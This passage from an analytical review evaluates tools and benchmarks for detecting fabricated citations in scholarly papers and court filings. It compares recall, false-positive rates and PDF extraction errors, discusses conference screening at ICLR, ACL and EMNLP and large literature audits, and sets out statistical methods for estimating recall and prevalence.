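| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | 86.0% | 100% | 92% |
| bibtex-updater | 92.9% | 7.6% | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 97.5% | 4.5% | 100% | 57% |

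The four models that worked from memory had false-positive rates from 3% to 86%, an even wider range than they had on HALLMARK's machine-learning papers. Qwen3-235B flagged 92% of the references with wrong authors, but this doesn't show skill because it flagged nearly as large a share of the valid articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged too few references and passed about two-thirds of the invented works. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether it had too little information about these subjects or had a high threshold for flagging.

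Wrong authors remained hard to detect, and both tools caught far fewer of them in ChatGPT's references than in constructed ones. Bibtex-updater caught 98% of the swapped author lists in HALLMARK's development set but only 3 of the 12 wrong author lists that ChatGPT produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 82% of the swapped lists but only 2 of the 11 ChatGPT lists on which it gave a verdict. Twelve references is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 12 extends only to 57%, still far below 98%.

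One likely reason is that HALLMARK replaces the whole author list with another paper's, whereas a chatbot that partly reproduces a real reference may get some of the names right. Kim and colleagues conclude from this set that their constructed errors are no harder to detect than authentic fabrications. For author errors, the results suggest that the constructed ones are too easy.

GPT-5.1 did best when it could call bibtex-updater, but it declined to judge 22 of the 341 references. The published rates imply that about 16 of these were valid articles and 6 were bad references. If authors treat "cannot tell" as a warning, the false-positive rate rises from 4.5% to about 13%. The model abstained on 5 of the 12 references with wrong authors and caught 4, or 33% if abstentions count as misses.

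Bibtex-updater's results also varied by subject and by the model that produced the references. It flagged none of the valid articles in the humanities, 5.6% in the social sciences and 12.3% in the natural sciences. Its recall was 99% on GPT-3.5's bad references and 84% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 invented fewer works, so a larger share of its errors were subtle. If later models have continued this trend, a test set from 2023 is easier than one collected today.

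The first scoring of this set was wrong because of the parser bug described earlier. Besides dropping final authors, the conversion deleted the ellipses that mark a deliberately shortened author list, so bibtex-updater treated these lists as cut without notice. It flagged valid articles as a result, which raised its false-positive rate. It also flagged some references that did have wrong authors, but only because of the missing ellipses. This raised its recall, so the bug would have looked like an improvement in a test that reported only recall.

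After the correction, 13 false flags and 12 misses remained. The false flags came from strict matching of subtitles and punctuation, and from differences between online and print dates.

### Fabrications from rejected and published papers

Li and colleagues collected 807 references from 647 submissions that ICLR 2026 had rejected for fabricated references, and 150 from 41 submissions to an unnamed conference. Their checker, CiteTracer, labelled 796 of the ICLR references (98.6%) and 133 of the other references (88.7%) hallucinated. It labelled the remaining 28 "potential" and passed none as real.

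They describe the combined result, 97.1%, as detection "without abstaining", but their "potential" label works much like an abstention because it marks cases that a person should settle. Recall is 97.1% if these cases count as passes and would be 100% if they counted as flags.

Seventeen of the 28 come from the unnamed conference, and the reason in each case was doubt about a variant of an author's name. CiteTracer may have failed to give a firm result on references that were in fact fabricated, or the chairs may have mistaken a nickname or transliteration for an invented author. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because the chairs' verdict is the only label these references have.

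*Hallucination Detector* reports a test of the AtomGPT checker on 100 fabrications from accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. The checker uses a language model to split each reference into fields, searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers and scores the best match:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal,

where each part runs from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial", and anything lower "likely hallucinated".

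It labelled 66 of the references likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. Recall is therefore 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it does not. Much of this gap comes from how the score is weighted. A reference that exactly copies a real title scores at least 60, even if every author and the journal are wrong, so it can never be labelled likely hallucinated. The partial references averaged 94 on title score and only 8 on author score.

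Counting "partial" as a flag is reasonable only if few valid references receive that label, and the test had no valid references.

The 94% is uncertain for two more reasons. The language model can extract different fields from the same reference on different runs, and the published result comes from a single set of verdicts. Semantic Scholar also sometimes returned nothing because of query limits. When that happens, the checker scores the reference zero and labels it "likely hallucinated", which counts as a success in this test but would be a false flag on a real paper.

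GPTZero's own checker first found all 100 references, so the set probably has too few of the kinds of fabrications that such programs miss. The same concern applies to many of HALLMARK's real-world items, because some come from the same NeurIPS list and others from large automated audits.

### A real-world set with valid references

Shi and colleagues sampled citations from papers and preprints and compared every key field with authoritative records. Their set includes valid references as well as fabricated ones, so it can be used to measure both false flags and recall.

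Their argument that generated fakes resemble those found in real texts is based on GPTZero's recall, which was 72.4% for both. A chi-square test found no evidence that the two rates differed by more than chance (p = 0.994).

The other checkers' results do not support the argument. Mixtral-8x7B's recall fell from 67% on generated fakes to 20% on fakes found in real texts, and Llama 3.3's fell from 44% to 18%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did clearly worse on the fakes from real texts. The difference is significant on the same chi-square test for five of the eight checkers, including the team's own.

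GPTZero's recall figures for generated fakes and for those found in real texts are also closer than one would expect. Even if its true recall were identical on both kinds, the rates measured on 2,500 generated fakes and 467 from real texts would typically differ by about two percentage points, but they differ by only 0.02 points. Gemini 3 Pro's two recall figures agree just as closely. Like the matching false-positive rates discussed earlier, this makes it doubtful that the two sets of counts are independent.

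### Five tools on three documents

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents that contained hallucinated citations. They checked every reference by hand and found 71 valid and 33 problematic. Their broad definition of "problematic" includes wrong titles, authors or venues, incorrect DOIs, references they could not verify, and mistakes about whether a work had been published.

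| Tool | Problematic references caught | Recall | Valid references flagged | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 97% | 36 of 71 | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 94% | 34 of 71 | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 88% | 28 of 71 | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 73% | 53 of 71 | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 55% | 20 of 71 | 28% | 47% |

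RefChecker had the highest recall of the five checkers, but it also flagged half of the valid references. Even HalluCiteChecker, which had the lowest false-positive rate, flagged more than a quarter of them. HalRef flagged valid references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were of no use for finding problematic references in these documents.

The other four tools differ mainly in how often they flag references. Each flags a problematic reference about twice as often as a valid one, so if 2% of references were problematic, all four would have a precision of about 4%.

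These figures are rough. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so recall mostly reflects performance on that document. The usual 95% interval for CheckIfExist's false-positive rate is 37% to 59%, but it assumes that errors are independent. If errors in the same document had a correlation of 0.05, the 71 valid references would provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would be wider. The test shows that these tools can produce many false flags, but it can't reliably rank tools with similar scores.

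The tools' designs suggest some causes. HalluCiteChecker searches only copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, so it has no record of most work outside computer science and a few neighbouring fields. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the two-column style of the ACL conferences, and other layouts could easily cause errors.

Abbonato released CheckIfExist without any measured error rates. Its published algorithm compares author lists across its three databases and marks any author missing from at least one list as potentially fabricated. If one database returns nothing, the rule marks every author on a real paper. A separate rule looks for capitalized words in the reference that do not match the title, the journal or any real author's surname, such as a spelled-out first name. Either rule could produce false flags, but Badalova and Mayr do not report how many came from each.

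### Errors from reading PDFs

Badalova and Mayr list inaccurate PDF extraction among the main practical problems, with sensitivity to BibTeX formatting, database gaps, query limits, and extra software that users have to set up correctly. They gave each tool whatever formats it accepted, so the inputs differed. In their comparison, HalluCiteChecker and Hallucinator accept only PDFs, while CheckIfExist and RefChecker also accept plain text and BibTeX. A tool could therefore wrongly flag a real reference because its search failed or because it misidentified where the title began or ended.

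Li and colleagues' tests make it possible to separate the two, because they ran Hallucinator on their constructed references as both BibTeX and PDFs. With BibTeX, it flagged 31 of 1,023 real references, or 3%. With PDFs, their results include its verdicts on only 579 of 1,015 real references, and it flagged 99 of these, or 17%. Both sets contained the same works, except for a few lost when the team produced the PDFs, so most of the increase probably comes from reading the references from the PDFs.

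Extraction cannot explain all of the differences, however. Hallucinator's 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test is more than twice its PDF rate in Li and colleagues' test, which used recent computer science papers that the databases cover well. Its recall was also 88% on Badalova and Mayr's three documents but about 26% on Li and colleagues' PDFs. Hallucinator bases its verdict on the title and authors, and about two-thirds of the constructed errors in those PDFs change some other field.

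Li and colleagues also measured extraction by itself, using three versions of CiteTracer's reader on the same pages:

| Field | Fixed rules only | With a language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| Venue | 92.0% | 99.7% |
| Volume | 93.5% | 99.8% |
| Location | 81.6% | 100% |

At 85.6% accuracy, a paper with 50 references would have about seven misread author lists, and a checker that compares authors strictly could flag all seven. The language model would reduce the number of misread lists to about one. The third version also gave the model an image of each reference, which raised accuracy from 96.5% to 98.5% for titles and from 93.1% to 96.5% for identifiers. A paper with 50 references that all had identifiers would still have nearly two misread identifiers.

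A fair test should run each checker on the original document and again on a hand-corrected list of the same references. The difference in false flags shows how many come from extraction errors. A set of confirmed fabrications cannot measure this, because a checker usually still flags a fabrication it has misread.

### Court filings

Fabricated citations also appear in legal documents. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker in October. The tool extracts case citations from a filing, then checks whether each case exists and whether it supports the text. The team tried it on 26 public court filings with falsified citations and released a dataset for later tests. The announcement gives a processing time of about eight minutes per document but no recall or false-positive rate, and there appears to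 be no published evaluation as of early December 2026.

The closest published figures come from *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which uses a mostly constructed benchmark. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into excerpts from American appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. With search tools, GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case and 97% of the citations whose case name did not match the volume and page. It caught only 18% of wrong page references within a case, because free databases often omit the official page numbers.

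The model also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report that should have been to volume 276. Briefs from before the chatbot era can contain errors even though they contain no AI fabrications, so a benchmark that labels all their citations valid would count correctly flagged errors as false positives. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate in their summary, so false positives on authentic filings remain largely untested.

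### How authentic and constructed references differ

The clearest measured difference between real-world fabrications and rule-based corruptions is the number of wrong fields. In Kim and colleagues' data, 79% of the fabrications have several, compared with 13% of the corruptions. In Li and colleagues' set of rejected references, CiteTracer assigned an average of 2.24 error codes to each one it detected.

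Several wrong fields give a checker several chances. If it notices each wrong field with probability q, independently of the others, it catches a reference with m wrong fields with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

For q = 75%, the formula gives 94% with two wrong fields and 98% with three. In the results given earlier, bibtex-updater's recall rises about as much, from 75% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall rises only from 88% to 95%, although the formula predicts about 99% for two wrong fields. Its chances of catching each wrong field are evidently not independent, perhaps because the model is less likely to question any part of a reference that looks plausible as a whole.

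The number of wrong fields also varies with the type of error. Invented works usually have several wrong fields, and most checkers detect such works easily anyway, so these figures do not show how much of the gain comes from the number of wrong fields alone.

The 79% figure depends on how people found the fabrications. Audits look for works that do not exist, so they seldom report a real paper with one wrong author. At least 45% of the bad references that *CiteAnchor* examined in Shi and colleagues' broader set had only one wrong field. A benchmark for finding invented works should therefore include many references with several wrong fields, while a benchmark for correcting reference lists needs more references with only one.

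Kim and colleagues also compared surface features of real and constructed fabrications (title length, number of authors and year). They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on nine types of error that had both kinds of fabrication. They found no significant difference for six types. The other three differed mainly in the number of authors, which averaged two or three in the real fabrications and three or four in the constructed ones.

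As they point out, this is not evidence that the two kinds are equivalent. Each type had only about 5 to 20 real references. With 10 real and 40 constructed references, the test detects a difference in title length only if the share of titles below some length differs by about 48 percentage points between the two kinds. Much smaller differences could matter and would go undetected.

References can match perfectly on these features and still differ in what a checker examines. A real title with one wrong author is much easier to mistake for a correct reference than the same title with three wrong authors, even when both references have the same length, year and number of authors.

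A better test would directly compare recall on real-world and constructed fabrications, with the largest acceptable difference set in advance. If a checker's true recall were 80% on both, the test would need about 270 real-world and 270 constructed fabrications of the same type to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 10 points of each other. HALLMARK has only 108 real-world fabrications across all its types.

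## Checkers in use: conference screening and audits of the literature

Conferences now run checkers on every submission, and several teams have run them on millions of published references. In both settings, valid and bad references appear in their real proportions, but nobody knows in advance which are which. People usually look up only the references that a checker flags, so they learn how many flags were right but seldom how many fabrications the checker missed.

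### Conference screening

ICLR 2026 ran a reference checker on its 19,525 valid submissions. The checker extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The program chairs write that it had "a significant false positive rate", so area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal a rejection.

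The ICLR chairs rejected 779 submissions outright for violations of all kinds. Li and colleagues collected fabricated references from 647 of these, so at least 3.3% of all ICLR submissions had a confirmed fabrication.

The chairs do not give the number of flags, so outsiders cannot calculate the false-positive rate. The numbers of references checked, references flagged and flags confirmed would be enough. The number of successful appeals would also show how often a false flag survived human review. At 39 references per paper, the average in Xu and colleagues' audit, ICLR's submissions would contain about 761,000 references. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 7,600 false flags, compared with the 807 fabrications that Li and colleagues collected.

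GPTZero scanned 300 of the submissions itself, and its staff confirmed a fabrication in 50. If the 300 were a random sample, about 3,250 submissions would have contained a fabrication, five times the 647. GPTZero predicted only that it would find hundreds, which suggests it did not choose the 300 at random. Authors also withdrew 5,042 submissions, and some may have contained fabrications that the chairs never had to act on.

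At ACL 2026, reviewers spotted many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected those submissions. The final check still found more than 100 affected papers among those that had passed review. The chairs do not report how many flags the human experts dismissed. They later added that the rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

Other conferences have since made screening routine. GPTZero announced that EMNLP 2026, another large conference on language processing, would run its checker on every reference in every submission, with senior committee members verifying the flags. A single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection, and the authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP 2026 and 2027. According to *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒*, an article on the Chinese site of the writing-tool company Paperpal, EMNLP rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors for unverifiable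 references. A false flag that gets past the human check thus affects four or five people on average, possibly for two years. EACL 2027 also screens with GPTZero.

### A share of papers is not a share of references

Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found fabricated references in 53, or 1.1%. This does not mean that 1.1% of the references were fabricated, because a paper counts as affected if it has one bad reference among dozens of good ones. If A is the share of papers affected, k the average number of bad references in an affected paper, and m the average number of references per paper, then

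share of bad references = A × k / m.

GPTZero confirmed 100 fabrications in the NeurIPS papers, so k, the average number per affected paper, is about 1.9. With 1.1% of papers affected and 39 references per paper, the share of bad references is 1.1% × 1.9 / 39, or about 0.05%. Xu and colleagues counted both shares directly in an audit of eight conferences and found that 1.07% of papers had at least one invalid reference, but only 0.03% of references were invalid.

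The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference also depends on the length of their reference lists. If each reference has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, then about 1.5% of papers with 30 references will contain a fabrication, and about 3% of papers with 60.

These figures are far below the 2% that Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference. Even among ICLR's submissions, only about 0.1% of references were fabricated (807 of some 761,000). At that rate, a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of less than 2%. The 2% rate may still be realistic, or even low, for a checker meant to find every wrong field, since ordinary errors are much more common than fabrications.

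### Audits of published papers

Xu and colleagues ran the same program first on references written by language models and then on published papers. About half of the model-written references were invalid. When they checked 400 of the flagged ones by hand, 392 were invalid, a precision of 98%. On published papers, only 739 of 2,530 flags (29%) were correct. The other flags were on real papers (1,301) and on websites and other non-academic sources (490).

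The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the references in published papers, far below the 3.7% for the best system in Kim and colleagues' comparison. One reason is that it compares only titles, so it accepts a reference with a real title and invented authors. Xu and colleagues also removed flags caused by misread PDFs before they counted the 2,530. A conference using the program would have to remove such flags too.

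The largest audit by number of references covers biomedicine. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Their system used each reference's identifier to retrieve a record, then compared that record with the reference. It searched four databases for the references that still looked wrong after filtering, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

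A check on 500 records put the system's precision at 91%, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 are not fabrications. Practical Neurology lists the check's failure to measure recall among the audit's limitations. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, calls the findings serious but asks for more detail on how the team validated the system and corrected its errors.

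The audit's recall may well be low. It excluded more than 28 million references that had no PubMed identifier. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find it only if the reference carried another work's identifier. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' matching software attached many of these identifiers by mistake.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central. They used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair misread titles, then searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real works stayed unmatched, as they had before chatbots existed, so the team treated the unmatched rate up to late 2022 as the method's normal error. They counted only the excess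 over that rate and did not try to judge individual references.

In August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 nonexistent citations in 2025.

This method tolerates false positives if their rate stays constant. If authors began to cite more works that databases lack, or databases became slower to add new ones, the excess would include real works. Other errors lower the estimate. The title search accepts a real title with invented authors, and the team accepted an untraceable title if several papers cited it, so a widely copied fabrication counts as real. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound. They also found that untraceable works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them have become much more common since 2024,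 which increases the risk that a checker will confirm a copied fabrication.

The two audits give very different figures for PubMed Central. One audit's rate of 0.27% amounts to roughly 1,400 nonexistent references per 10,000 papers in August 2025, whereas Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 at the end of that year. References without identifiers could explain much of the gap. Neither audit measured recall well enough to show which figure is more accurate.

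Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few very bad papers cause the problem, because most affected papers have only a small share of unmatched references. Their explanation fits arXiv better than SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. If those papers have reference lists of average length, they account for more than half of the excess (at least 1.0 of the 1.91 points). An audit that samples a few hundred SSRN papers could therefore get a very different result depending on how many of these papers it includes.

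Ordinary human review stops few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, and that 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the published version.

Denny and colleagues relied more on people in their audit of computing education. They began with 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021 and matched 39,620 of them to the publisher's records. A program picked out matched references whose listed authors differed from the record, and two coders examined 828 of these. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data were wrong, as when "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 references were acceptable variants, and 225 had errors in the author list.

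From the unmatched references, the team took 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue and kept the 239 whose titles did not appear in Semantic Scholar. They searched by hand for these 239 and the 225 references with author errors, and a second reviewer checked any for which they found no credible record. Only 30 of the 464 candidates were fabricated, as mentioned earlier, so about 94% were false alarms even after several rounds of filtering.

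All 30 fabricated references appeared in papers from 2025 and 2026. The absence of any from 2021 to 2024 suggests that the procedure did not often mislabel ordinary errors as fabrications. If it had, it would have flagged some in those years too. But the team did not examine the other 73,000 or so unmatched references, so 30 is a minimum.

| Source | Papers affected | References judged bad |
|---|---|---|
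| ICLR 2026 submissions, from Li and colleagues' collection | 3.3% | about 0.1% |
| GPTZero, NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | about 0.05% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020–2025 | 1.07% | 0.03% |
| Denny and colleagues, 2021–2026 | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| Topaz and colleagues, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.11% | 0.004% |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | not comparable | 0.21% to 1.91% |

The first five rows are counts of fabrications that a person or program identified, while the last is an estimate of the total number of nonexistent titles. Rows that cover several years also understate the current rate. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the share of affected papers was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the five years before. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

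### Automatic labels checked by people

Large studies often treat a program's labels as correct. Two studies compared such labels with human judgments, and both used references written by language models.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 1, with 60% of the weight on the title. They labelled a reference "existing" if it scored at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it scored below 0.60, and "unresolved" otherwise. They then looked up 100 of the references by hand, split roughly equally among the three labels.

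| Program's label | Person: existing | Person: unresolved | Person: fabricated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 | 0.88 |

The program and the people agreed on 75 of the 100. Given how often each used the three labels, they would have agreed on 33 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.63.

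The "unresolved" label hides many fabrications. When Claude Sonnet wrote references under the plainest prompt, the program labelled 15.7% fabricated and 46.2% unresolved. If the hand-checked proportions hold for these references, the true share of fabrications is

0.157 × 29/33 + 0.462 × 16/35 = 35%,

more than twice the labelled share. The "fabricated" label alone would catch only about 40% of them. Counting "unresolved" as a flag too would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 14% of the real works. Each precision rests on only 32 to 35 references, so these are rough figures.

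Naboulsi had a program check 40,840 references against five databases. The program agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. One reason is that it could not distinguish a work that does not exist from one that its databases lack. Another is that the human labels also covered whether a real work supported the claim, so the 46% understates how well the program judged existence alone. One person assigned all the labels, so how often two people would have agreed is unknown.

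Naboulsi then had a language model with web search recheck the references that the program had not confirmed as real. An earlier validation had suggested that the confirmed ones did not need rechecking, but this was false for the new data. One of the study's main estimates was the share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation when chat-trained models were asked for sources. Re-judging 6,852 doubtful references raised it from 57% to 74%. Validating a program on one collection is therefore weak evidence that its labels are right on another.

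### Estimating recall from unflagged references

An audit can estimate its recall by checking a random sample of the references that it did not flag. Suppose a checker flags 300 of 10,000 references, and people confirm that 100 of the 300 are fabricated. They then look up 500 of the 9,700 unflagged references and find one fabrication. Each reference in the sample stands for 9,700 / 500, or 19.4, so the checker probably missed about 19 fabrications:

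recall = 100 / (100 + 19.4) = 84%.

The estimate of missed fabrications is very uncertain because it rests on a single case. Finding one fabrication in 500 references is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1%, which would mean 108 missed fabrications, so the 95% interval for recall runs from about 48% to 99%. If the sample had contained no fabrications, by the rule of three there could still be as many as 58 misses, and recall could be as low as 63%. Looking up 2,500 references and finding five fabrications would give the same recall estimate of 84%, with a narrower interval of about 69% to 94%.

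Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references their program had passed and found none invalid. They chose 400 to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which is suitable when the share of invalid references is near 50% but far too coarse when it is well below 1%. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of the 2.2 million passed references could be invalid, or about 16,500. Since people confirmed that 739 of the flagged references were invalid, the program's recall could be as low as 4%. To support a recall of at least 80%, the team would have had to check about 36,000 passed references and find none invalid.

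A second checker can reduce this work. Suppose people confirm that 80 of the references it flagged are fabricated, and the first checker had flagged 70 of those 80. The first checker's recall is then about 70 / 80, or 88%. This assumes the two checkers make mistakes independently. If both accept any reference with a real title, they will miss the same fabrications and the estimate will be too high.

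### Correcting a raw flag rate

If nobody has checked the flags, the share of references flagged can still give an estimate of prevalence. Let q be that share, R the recall, F the false-positive rate and p the prevalence. The flags consist of right ones and wrong ones, so

q = Rp + F(1 − p), and therefore p = (q − F) / (R − F).

If a checker with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 3% of references, the estimated share of references that are actually bad is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Reporting the raw 3% would overstate that share by a factor of about 2.6.

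The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The table shows the estimated prevalence when the checker flags 3% of references.

| False-positive rate | Recall of 70% | Recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3.0% | 0% | 0% |

Measuring a false-positive rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 valid references that resemble those in the audit. A rate from a benchmark in another field could easily be wrong by more than half a point. If that rate is higher than the share of references flagged in the audit, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which clearly shows that the rate does not apply.

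The correction seldom works with an ordinary checker when fabrications are rare. If 0.1% of references are fabricated, a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will flag 5.085% of all references, compared with 5% if none were fabricated. Almost any uncertainty about the false-positive rate will be larger than that difference. Zhao and colleagues could subtract a baseline because they had measured it on a very large set of references from the same archives. Their subtraction is the same correction with recall set to 100%. If their search detects only 80% of nonexistent titles, the total for 2025 would be about 184,000 instead of 146,932.
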